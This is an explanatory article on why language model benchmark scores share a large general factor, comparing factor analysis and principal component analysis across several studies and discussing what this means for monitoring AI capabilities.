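# Few factors behind language model benchmark scores, and what that means for monitoring AI capabilities

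## What does it mean that benchmark results have few dimensions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, others of competition mathematics or short programming problems, and developers usually publish scores on about a dozen when they release a model. These scores are strongly correlated, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics tends to beat them at programming and law questions too. Statisticians say that such results have few dimensions, meaning that a few numbers per model can reproduce most of the differences between models on a much longer list of tests. The methods for finding those numbers come from psychology, where Charles Spearman developed the first of them to analyze children's school marks.

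### The score matrix

The data are a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled such a table from developers' technical reports and outside evaluations. It covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. Of its 546 cells, 246 (45%) contain a score, although Krakauer puts the coverage at 42%.

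The gaps depend on when a model was released. Models from before 2023 have no scores on benchmarks created later, and developers of recent models have stopped reporting scores on the old ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects, has results for 30 of the 39 models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, has results for about a fifth of them. Only 19 models have scores on all five benchmarks that Krakauer treats as the core.

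Researchers who want a full table can run the tests themselves. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 60 models and 44 tasks, averaging each score over three differently worded prompts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covered more models by using a public leaderboard's results for 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The choice of models and tasks affects all the later analysis, because the statistics describe differences among those models on those tasks. A test adds no differences to the table if every model scores 95% on it or if no model can do it yet.

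The correlation between two columns is +1 when the models' scores on one benchmark rise in a straight line with their scores on the other, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Krakauer found eight benchmarks with enough models in common and computed all 28 correlations between them. All were positive, with a mean of 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande, a set of everyday language puzzles, and MATH, a set of competition problems, and the highest was 0.96. Krakauer accepted pairs with as few as five models in common and calls the conclusions from such small samples provisional. In another selection from the same matrix, the correlation between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04.

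### Spearman's observation

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman described the same pattern in schoolchildren. He obtained pupils' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music at a preparatory school, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All fifteen correlations between the six measures were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. His samples were also small, and the main correlation from this school was based on 22 pupils.

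Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on some common function, or group of functions, and that each also needs something of its own. To measure the two parts, he estimated each activity's correlation with the common function, corrected it for measurement error and squared it. For mathematics the correlation was 0.86, which gives 0.74 when squared, so he put the ratio of common to specific at 74 to 26. The ratio was 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for telling apart two nearly equal weights. So even in this first analysis, the common part's share varied widely between abilities, although all the correlations were positive.

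Spearman left open what the common function might be. Krakauer also distinguishes the statistical regularity from the further claim that one capacity inside the person or the model produces it. Correlations can establish the regularity without settling whether that claim is true.

### The factor model

Later psychologists turned Spearman's idea into an equation, which Kearns gives in its simplest form:

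x = Lf + e

It describes one language model and its scores on p benchmarks, which the analyst tries to account for with a smaller number k of factors. A factor is an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from the correlations between benchmark scores. The symbols stand for the following:

- x is the list of the model's p scores.
- f is the list of its k factor scores, one number for its standing on each factor.
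- L is a table with p rows and k columns. Its entries are the loadings, which give how strongly each benchmark's scores move with each factor. All models share the same L.
- e is a list of p leftovers, one per benchmark.

Before fitting, analysts usually put all benchmarks on one scale. From each score, they subtract the benchmark's average across models, then divide by the benchmark's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average model. Suppose there is a single factor, a model has a value of 1.5 on it, and a benchmark has a loading of 0.9. The predicted score is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If the model scores 1.00, the difference of −0.35 is its residual on that benchmark.

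The analyst observes only x and has to infer the rest from the correlations, which requires some assumptions. In the version that Maimon and colleagues use, the factors have a variance of 1 and do not correlate with one another, and the leftovers correlate neither with the factors nor among themselves. The correlation between two benchmarks then equals the product of their loadings if there is one factor, or the sum of those products if there are several. The variance of each benchmark, which the rescaling has set to 1, consists of shared variance, which is the sum of the squared loadings, and unique variance, which is the remainder. For example, a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 on a single factor has 81% shared and 19% unique variance. Fitting the model means searching for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations in the data.

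A factor is general when all or nearly all benchmarks load positively on it. If a general factor were the only factor, and it left little variation unexplained, Krakauer's 546 cells could be reduced to 39 factor scores and 14 loadings, plus the average and spread of each benchmark. The approximate rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce it closely, and for this table it would be about one.

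With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, because the analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit. Rotation also doesn't change the total share of variance that the factors explain. Analysts pick the rotation that is easiest to read and name the factors after the tasks that load most heavily on them, so a label such as "reasoning" is an interpretation. Maimon and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, propose the names.

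A benchmark's unique variance combines ability specific to its subject with noise from ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and prompts that happen to suit one model and confuse another. *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model with Unique Factors* shows through derivations and simulations that the usual estimate of unique variance is close to the sum of the two. Spearman could separate them for school subjects because he had several gradings of the same pupils, but a single score per model and benchmark does not allow that. This matters in practice because repeated testing averages out noise but not specific ability.

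Whether an ability counts as specific also depends on the other benchmarks in the matrix. If the matrix contains only one cybersecurity benchmark, any ability peculiar to cybersecurity is counted in that benchmark's unique variance. With three more cybersecurity benchmarks, the same ability may appear as a factor.

### Why principal component analysis gives higher percentages

Many analyses of benchmark scores instead use principal component analysis (PCA), which makes no assumption about unobserved causes. PCA finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It continues until there are as many of these components as benchmarks and no variance is left. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Each benchmark contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the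 number of benchmarks. Dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's explained variance, the share of the differences between models that it accounts for.

Kearns shows that if an analyst keeps the first few components and reads them as factors, PCA becomes the factor model with e set to zero. All variance then counts as shared. For example, if a benchmark's odd answer format lowers half the models' scores, PCA has no error term for the resulting variance, so that variance becomes part of the components. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, so its explained variance is lower on the same data.

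Factor analysis and principal component analysis differ most when benchmarks have nothing in common. If five benchmarks are uncorrelated, factor analysis should find no shared variance, but each of the five principal components explains 20% of the variance, because together they must account for all of it. In small samples, chance correlations make the first component larger. Krakauer shuffled the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, each column separately, so that any correlation between columns was accidental. In 5% of the shuffles, the first eigenvalue was 2.06 or more, which is 41% of the variance. In a table that small, a first component that explains 40% of the variance would therefore be weak evidence that the benchmarks have anything in common.

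### How many factors to keep

Analysts need a rule for separating factors from noise. The Kaiser rule, the oldest in common use, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark contributes. This tends to keep too many components, since chance alone lifts the largest eigenvalues above 1, as the shuffled columns show. Parallel analysis corrects for this by shuffling each column many times (10,000 in Krakauer's case), calculating the eigenvalues each time, and keeping a factor only if its real eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. In Krakauer's table of nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough for the Kaiser rule but below the 1.92 required by parallel analysis. A second factor could still exist, because with only nine models it would have had to be very strong to pass.

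Held-out prediction is a more practical test. The analyst hides some of the scores, estimates the factors from the rest and predicts the hidden ones. Extra factors always improve the fit to the visible scores, but at some point they start fitting noise and the predictions get worse. Kearns used this kind of test to compare methods, leaving out one task at a time, and reports that his model predicted the missing task better than a PCA-based one. His model has separate error terms but also uses the size of each language model, so the gain is not due to the error terms alone. The choice of rule can change the number of factors considerably. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, so their count is more likely to be too high than too low.

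### A worked example

Suppose there are five benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.8, close to the average in Krakauer's data. Their 5×5 correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else.

In PCA, the first component gives all five benchmarks the same weight, so it is the average of the five scores, up to scale. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix, 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. Every other component contrasts some benchmarks with others, with weights that add up to zero. For example, the first benchmark minus the second has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. There are four independent contrasts, all with this eigenvalue. The five eigenvalues add up to 4.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 5, which is the total variance, so the first component explains 4.2 / 5 = 84% of it.

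In a factor model with one factor, the product of any two loadings has to be 0.8, so each loading is the square root of 0.8, or 0.894. Each benchmark shares 80% of its variance with the others, and the remaining 20% is unique to it. The PCA figure is 84%, four points higher, because PCA has no error term. Averaging five scores reduces their unique variance to a fifth of 20%, or 4%, but does not remove it, and PCA includes that 4% in the component. With 20 benchmarks, the unique variance left in the average would be 1%, and the PCA figure would be 81%.

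*Neural and Genetic Bases for Human Ability Traits* describes PCA a little differently, as a model in which every variable has the same amount of error. That is true in this example. Subtracting the common error of 0.2 from the first eigenvalue leaves 4.0, which is 80% of 5, so the two methods agree. Real benchmarks differ in how noisy they are, so this agreement is specific to the example.

Even when the shared factors explain 80% or 84% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, individual scores can differ substantially from their predictions. With 80% explained, the remaining variance is 0.2, so a model's score typically differs from its prediction by √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations. If scores on the benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, that is about 9 points. If the residuals are normally distributed, about one model in twenty would score more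 than 17 points above or below its prediction.

That calculation also understates the prediction error, because it assumes that the analyst knows the model's factor score exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the benchmarks that have been run. The table below gives the error in predicting one benchmark from others in the same family, with every pair still correlated at 0.8.

| Other benchmarks run | Variance predicted | Typical error (standard deviations) |
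|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 78% | 0.47 |
| No limit | 80% | 0.45 |

The first benchmark removes most of the prediction error that other benchmarks can remove. Adding more after the fourth hardly helps, and no number of them brings the error below 0.45. Reducing it further requires running the benchmark being predicted, or another that also measures what the rest miss.

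Krakauer's core set consists of MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. For the 19 models with complete results, the eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and the first component explains 90% of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.875, the first eigenvalue would be the same, but the other four would be 0.125 each. In the real data, the second component accounts for more than half of the remaining variance. Chance produces some inequality in a sample of 19, and the second component does not pass parallel analysis. But if the benchmarks did share something beyond the general factor, the first sign of it would appear in this component.

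### The question for monitoring

Monitoring here means repeatedly measuring new models to give warning before a capability becomes dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through producing a pathogen. The law already relies on such measurement. Kearns points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", with benchmarks listed as one way to assess them.

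Testing every model in every domain takes money and scarce experts. If scores in different domains are correlated, a monitor might be able to test a few domains and infer the rest. Whether this works for mathematics, for example, depends on how mathematics scores relate to other scores. According to Kearns, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz. If the correlation between them is no stronger, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, and a mathematics test would add little to a general one. If it is stronger, a general score will miss something specific to mathematics.

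Explained variance averages over all the models in a table, most of them harmless. A monitor also cares about the error for one new model, often stronger than any in the table, on one capability where models may not have differed so far. Kearns describes a modular arithmetic task on which smaller language models appeared to fail altogether, until accuracy began to climb at around 10²² computing operations of training. How sudden such a rise looks depends partly on the scoring rule. But while every model fails, the task's column has no variance, so its loadings can't be estimated. The worked example assumed a unique variance of 20%. For a dangerous capability, somebody has to measure the unique variance, which requires tests in the domain that the monitor hoped to skip.

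## How many dimensions have the studies found?

Researchers have reported between one and eight factors. Nearly every data set has a large general factor, and researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors to count beside it. That count depends on the method, the number of models and the range of tests.

### The first analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first study of this kind. They used scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The newest model dated from January 2023. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56.

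The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by weighing each solution's fit against its complexity, indicated three factors. The factor named comprehension explained 33% of the variance and covered tasks such as summarizing news articles and answering questions about a passage. Language modeling explained 31%, mainly in tasks that only require predicting the next piece of a text. Reasoning explained 17% and covered mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles.

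The three factors reproduced the correlations poorly. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again got three factors with mostly the same tasks. But both analyses used the same 29 models, so the second could not show whether other models would produce the same factors.

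Two of the factors that Burnell and colleagues found depend heavily on one or two models. The paper lists every model's score on every factor, in standard deviations from the average. On the reasoning factor, two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score above 3, and no other model scores above 1.04. Based on the sum of squared scores, these two models account for 78% of the factor's variance, so the factor mostly reflects how they differed from the other 27. That may be why it also includes a task on classifying toxic comments, with a loading of 0.83. On the language modeling factor, one small model with a score of −4.00 accounts for 56% of the variance.

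Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general one, because this analysis allowed the factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, while reasoning and language modeling correlated at 0.22. The first principal component of the three factors would explain about 60% of their variance, compared with 33% if they were uncorrelated.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for human-like abilities in a much larger sample, as Kearns recounts. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. They specified in advance which tests should load on which ability, following a standard theory of human intelligence, rather than letting the data suggest the factors. The abilities in that theory include reasoning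 with new problems, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

That division did not fit the scores acceptably. The model that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily (0.81 on average), and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The mean correlation between tests was 0.73.

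### Recent results

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks that are still in common use. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes test results for language models. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

All ten tests had high loadings on the general factor, but the share of variance left unexplained varied. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had the highest loading, 0.943, which leaves only 11% of its variance unexplained. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had a loading of 0.870, which leaves 24% unexplained. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had the lowest loading, 0.768, which leaves 41% unexplained. Even if an analyst knew a model's general factor score exactly, the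 typical error in predicting its Humanity's Last Exam result would be 0.64 standard deviations, almost twice the 0.33 for GPQA Diamond. This may be because weaker models get so few of the exam's questions right that small chance differences determine their order.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models puzzles adapted from neuropsychological tests. Each model's average score on the puzzles correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one visual puzzle, in which the model picks the missing piece of a 3×3 pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is only a hint that a table made up mainly of text tests leaves out a visual ability.

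One factor also dominates benchmark scores in Danish. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models on eight Danish tasks, including the official citizenship test, summarizing news and recognizing names in text. The paper gives the number of models as 54 in one place and 83 in another. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept one factor.

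The abstract gives 95% for this factor. A single factor can't explain more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% presumably refers only to the shared variance. Holm and colleagues mention that Ilić got similar results in 2023 from the Open LLM Leaderboard and an older set of language tests called GLUE. That analysis used different data from the one with 591 models.

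The Danish factor may not be the same as the English one, because a factor common to all the tests in a table can still be specific to their language. Overall Danish scores correlated at about 0.5 with each of two English rankings, but these comparisons included only 12 and 15 models, and the 95% confidence intervals had lower bounds of −0.2 and 0. A model's training in Danish may explain part of the difference.

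Maimon and colleagues reported the highest count, eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. Some of these factors have strong loadings from many tasks. Nine tasks load at 0.78 or higher on the factor they call general language understanding, and eight load at 0.79 or higher on one for reading and summarizing documents. The factor for social and ethical judgment has much weaker support. Its highest positive loading is 0.38, so it explains 14% of the variance in the task with that loading.

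The grading may also contribute to the pattern. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the free-text answers, and several free-text tasks load on the document factor. If DeepSeek-R1 gave higher scores to a certain style of answer, this would raise the correlations between those tasks.

Kearns treated 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, as separate tests. The mean rank correlation between pairs of subtasks, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.64. Two subtasks about recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while a subtask about judging statements about sports and one about working out who is lying in a chain of claims correlated at only 0.11. Parallel analysis kept five factors. One explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, a second explained 16%, and the other three together explained 12%.

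Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to a broader collection of 39 benchmarks. The first component explained only about half of the variance.

### Putting the results on one scale

The published percentages are not directly comparable, because some refer to all variance, some to shared variance, and some to several factors together. The share of variance explained by the first principal component is a more uniform measure. This share is at least r + (1 − r)/p, where p is the number of standardized tests and r is their mean correlation, because the plain average of the tests explains that much and the first component always explains at least as much as the average.

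This gives at least 58% (0.56 + 0.44/27) for Burnell and colleagues and at least 75% for Ilić and Gignac. Haznitrama and colleagues published loadings instead of correlations, but multiplying the loadings in pairs gives a mean correlation of about 0.75 and a lower limit of 77%.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | 3 | At least 58% |
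| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 leaderboard tests | Factor analysis with factors set in advance | 1 general, 1 smaller | At least 75% |
| Holm and colleagues | 54 or 83 | 8 Danish tasks | PCA and factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | 8 | Not reported |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 5 | At least 73% |
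| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | At least 77% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA, parallel analysis | 1 | 90% |

The figure for Kearns comes from a series of component analyses that each left out one subtask. In every analysis, the first component explained at least 73% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose forecasting method Kearns tested, found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance for 77 models on seven benchmarks.

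The number of factors a study keeps is a poor guide to the size of the first component. Kearns kept five factors and Haznitrama and colleagues kept one, although a single dimension accounts for about three quarters of the variance in both data sets.

### Why the counts differ

Part of the difference between five factors and one comes from the number of models. Both studies used parallel analysis, which counts a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce, and that threshold is lower in larger samples. For unrelated tests, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at about 1.5 with 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and at about 1.1 with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks. A weak second factor could therefore be counted in Kearns's table but not in the smaller one, even if it were equally strong in both.

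However, Kearns's sample is less informative than its size suggests, because many models on such leaderboards are slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their models for this reason, but Kearns removed only models with missing results. If hundreds of models are derived from one model, a peculiarity of that model can look like a factor supported by hundreds of independent observations.

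In Maimon and colleagues' table of 60 models and 44 tasks, chance alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3.2, far above the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1. A strong general factor leaves less variance for the later factors, so 3.2 would be too strict a cutoff for them, but some of the eight factors may still be noise.

Maimon and colleagues defend their count with stability tests. They measured the angle between the factors from different solutions, where 0° means identical. When they removed 30% of the models at random, the angles stayed below 14°. When they extracted six or seven factors instead of eight, some factors merged or disappeared, and the angles rose to between 43° and 60°. These tests show that the eight factors don't depend on a few models, unlike the reasoning factor of Burnell and colleagues. The tests don't compare the factors with what random data would produce, as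 parallel analysis would.

#### Principal components or factors

The choice between the two methods affects the percentages more than the overall finding. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance (the square of its average loading, 0.81). The first principal component of the same data would explain at least 75%, because it also includes some of the variance that the smaller factor explains and some that is unique to individual benchmarks.

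The choice of method matters more for the later dimensions. Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on their own table and found that the first dimension was similar, but the others matched only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.73 for the two sets of model scores.

They preferred factor analysis partly because its results agreed better with human judgment. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The corresponding average from PCA correlated at 0.28. But the plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, about 0.86, so this comparison is weak evidence for the factor model.

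#### Which tests are in the table

A narrow ability can appear as a factor only if several tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues had four tasks that measured language modeling directly, and these formed their own factor. The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis include only one devoted to mathematics, AIME 2025, so a separate mathematical ability could not have appeared as a factor. If such an ability exists, its effect is part of the 24% of AIME's variance that is unique to that test.

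None of the ten benchmarks behind the one-factor result is devoted to cybersecurity or dangerous biology, so the result is no evidence that those capabilities follow the same factor. A wider set of benchmarks, like Epoch's, can measure more separate abilities, which may be one reason its first component is smaller.

Splitting a benchmark into subtasks also tends to increase the number of dimensions found. Models that are good at one of judging sports statements and spotting liars are often mediocre at the other, but the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard averages over both tasks, so an analysis of whole benchmarks can't detect the difference. Subtask scores are also noisier, because most of the subtasks Kearns used have 250 questions or fewer. At 50% accuracy, 250 questions give a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

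#### How different the models are

Correlations between benchmarks are higher when the sample includes both very weak and very strong models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of general ability, which has a variance of 1 across models, and a part unique to that benchmark, which has a variance of 0.25. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. In a group of models whose general ability is only half as spread out, its variance is 0.25. If the unique part's variance stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. With five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance drops from 84% to 60%.

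Most of the samples include very different models. Holm and colleagues compared models with 124 million parameters with the best commercial systems of 2024, and the models on Kearns's leaderboard range from less than one billion parameters to more than 140 billion. Someone monitoring AI capabilities usually wants to compare a new model with its closest rivals, and among those the general factor should explain less of the variation in scores than the studies report.

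#### Floors, ceilings and the logit transformation

Factor analysis assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability. Accuracy can't keep rising that way, because it starts near the guessing rate and stops at 100%. Scores on an easy test separate weak models and then level off, while scores on a hard test separate only the strong ones. A straight-line model can't reproduce these curves with one factor, and it may add another that groups tests by difficulty. In Kearns's analysis of the raw scores, the second factor loaded most strongly on some of the harder subtasks, as one would expect if it were grouping tests this way.

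Kearns therefore repeated the analysis with a logit transformation, which stretches the scale at both ends:

transformed score = log((score − c) / (1 − score))

Here c is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 0.25 on a test with four answer options. A rise from 60% to 65% then counts as 0.27 units, and a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.77.

Before the transformation, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and another for 16%. Afterwards there were three, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%, and the fit improved. Adding the size of each language model to the analysis barely changed these shares, so the transformation, not model size, split the dominant factor. But difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the third factor, because it covered much the same subtasks as the earlier second one.

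Kearns's model allows its factors to correlate, and two correlated factors can describe nearly the same data as one dominant factor, so it would be wrong to conclude that the general factor was an artifact. The transformation also magnifies small differences just above the guessing rate. On the four-option test, a rise from 26% to 31% counts as 1.86 units, although a model could gain those five points by lucky guessing. The transformation is undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate.

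#### Missing scores

Analysts also have to decide how to handle missing scores. Burnell and colleagues included only models missing scores on fewer than three tasks, and Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results. Tables built from developers' announcements have too many gaps to exclude models this way, so analysts often estimate the missing scores.

How analysts fill in missing scores can make the general factor look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and half the scores on each are missing at random. If the analyst replaces every missing score with the benchmark's average, the correlation falls to 0.4, and the general factor looks much weaker than it is. Estimating each missing score from the model's other results makes the factor look stronger than it is, because the estimates follow the general pattern more closely than real scores would.

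### Whether the factors belong to the models or to the sample

This supports a broader objection that factors describe a particular group of models and tests, not the abilities of any one model. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included. Kearns adds that the population of language models is unlike the human populations for which psychologists developed the method. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the population changes much faster than a human one. Citing Zhou and colleagues (2025), he says these changes make it hard to find factors that others can reproduce.

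Maimon and colleagues tested how well factors carry over to later models by estimating them from 48 earlier models and using them to reconstruct the scores of the 12 newest. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones, depending on how many they held out. They conclude that the newer models have moved within the existing set of abilities without adding new dimensions. An error three to four times as large doesn't establish that, because the error would also rise if the newer models had strengths that the old factors could not capture. The increase matters for a monitor under either reading, because it needs to predict new models' scores.

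Zhou and colleagues have proposed an alternative called ADeLe. It rates each task on fixed scales for demands such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, rather than deriving abilities from correlations. A model's ability on a scale depends on how demanding tasks can get before it starts to fail. Adding fifty weak models to the comparison would change every loading in a factor analysis but not these ratings. The ratings can also help predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't tried, provided someone has rated that task.

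Fixed scales still depend on human choices. Someone has to decide which demands deserve a scale and how to rate them, and a demand that nobody thought of will be missing from every model's profile. They also don't show how far models that are strong in one respect tend to be strong in the others, which is the question factor analysis addresses. Anyone monitoring models who hopes to skip some tests still needs those correlations, measured on models close to the ones they will judge.

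## Why do scores on unlike tasks rise together?

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in largely unrelated subjects. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and compared how they rank the same models. The median rank correlation between benchmarks in different categories was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

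Factor analysis describes how scores on unlike tasks rise together, but it doesn't explain why. All the tasks might depend on one underlying ability. Larger or newer models might be better at everything. Developers might use similar training data, or train their models for every popular benchmark. Several of these explanations can be true together, so the question is how much each contributes.

### Deep and contingent worlds

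Burnham describes two extreme possibilities in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the work that improves one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

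The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of mostly unselected web text, yet they overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a contingent world has five separate abilities, and every developer divides its budget equally among them. A developer with twice the budget gets a model that is better at all five. These models' scores would have a strong general factor, but it would measure budgets. The equation x = Lf + e fits equally well whether f is an ability or a budget.

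If a developer stopped paying for legal training material but continued all its other work, its law scores would keep rising in the deep world and stall in the contingent one. Published scores provide few such tests of which world we are in, because developers seldom drop a subject and rarely disclose how they divide their effort.

Burnham finds weak evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at the coding work the company prioritizes but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized data for particular industries is stronger evidence, because much of that data would be unnecessary in a purely deep world. But developers might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

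He suggests testing models on unusual tasks they can't have practiced and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

### The same dispute in psychology

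Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century, as Krakauer recounts. Spearman came to think of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations could arise without any general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, each test draws on some of them, and two tests correlate because they share elements.

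Even a perfect fit to a one-factor model can't establish that there is one ability. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses 800 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share about 640 skills, and their scores correlate at 640/800 = 0.8. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, one factor with loadings of 0.894 reproduces the correlations, as in the worked example in the first section. Yet none of the skills is general, and each contributes only a tiny part of any score.

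In a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out independent and then help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes history lessons easier to follow. Under this theory, the correlations come from transfer between abilities, again without a common source.

Krakauer applies the distinction to language models. The correlations resemble Spearman's general ability if they come from the way all these models process text, but are closer to a statistical regularity if they come from common training text or from later models being better. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they know the release date of every model and the size of many, and can train some of them further.

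### Model size and training compute

Kearns tested how much model size contributes to the correlations between 19 subtasks across his 4,395 open models. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the model's parameter count. He then subtracted the predictions from the scores and correlated the remainders. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth. Some pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the general pattern remained.

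A drop from 0.64 to 0.48 makes size look less important than it is. Suppose a third quantity, such as size, explains the same share s of the variance in two benchmarks. Removing its effect changes their correlation r to

(r − s) / (1 − s)

The numerator is the remaining shared variance, and the denominator is the remaining total variance. With r = 0.64, the new correlation is 0.48 when s is about 0.31. This value of s is plausible because size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual subtasks. On this estimate, size accounts for 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half of what the subtasks share. The calculation is approximate because it treats an average of many rank correlations as if it were the correlation between a single pair of subtasks.

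Size also plays a large but partial role in other samples. Kearns reports that size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. Burnell and colleagues found that their comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. They also found that their three factors related differently to size and to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They warn that a change that improves one ability might impair another.

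#### What the factor models add

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is illusory and stands in for model size. In his plain factor model, one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variance, and size predicts 47% of the differences in language models' scores on that factor. His preferred factor model, which includes size and the logit transformation, has two factors instead, with shares of 41% and 36%. But the transformation alone produces almost the same split, so these results don't show that controlling for size removes the general factor.

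Adding language model size to the analysis lowers the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes both poor fit and extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743, so size does carry information about the scores. The three largest factors in the preferred statistical model still rise with size, and each starts to rise at a larger size than the one before. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, while the third covers tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Growing scale alone could therefore produce several factors if different tasks become possible at different sizes.

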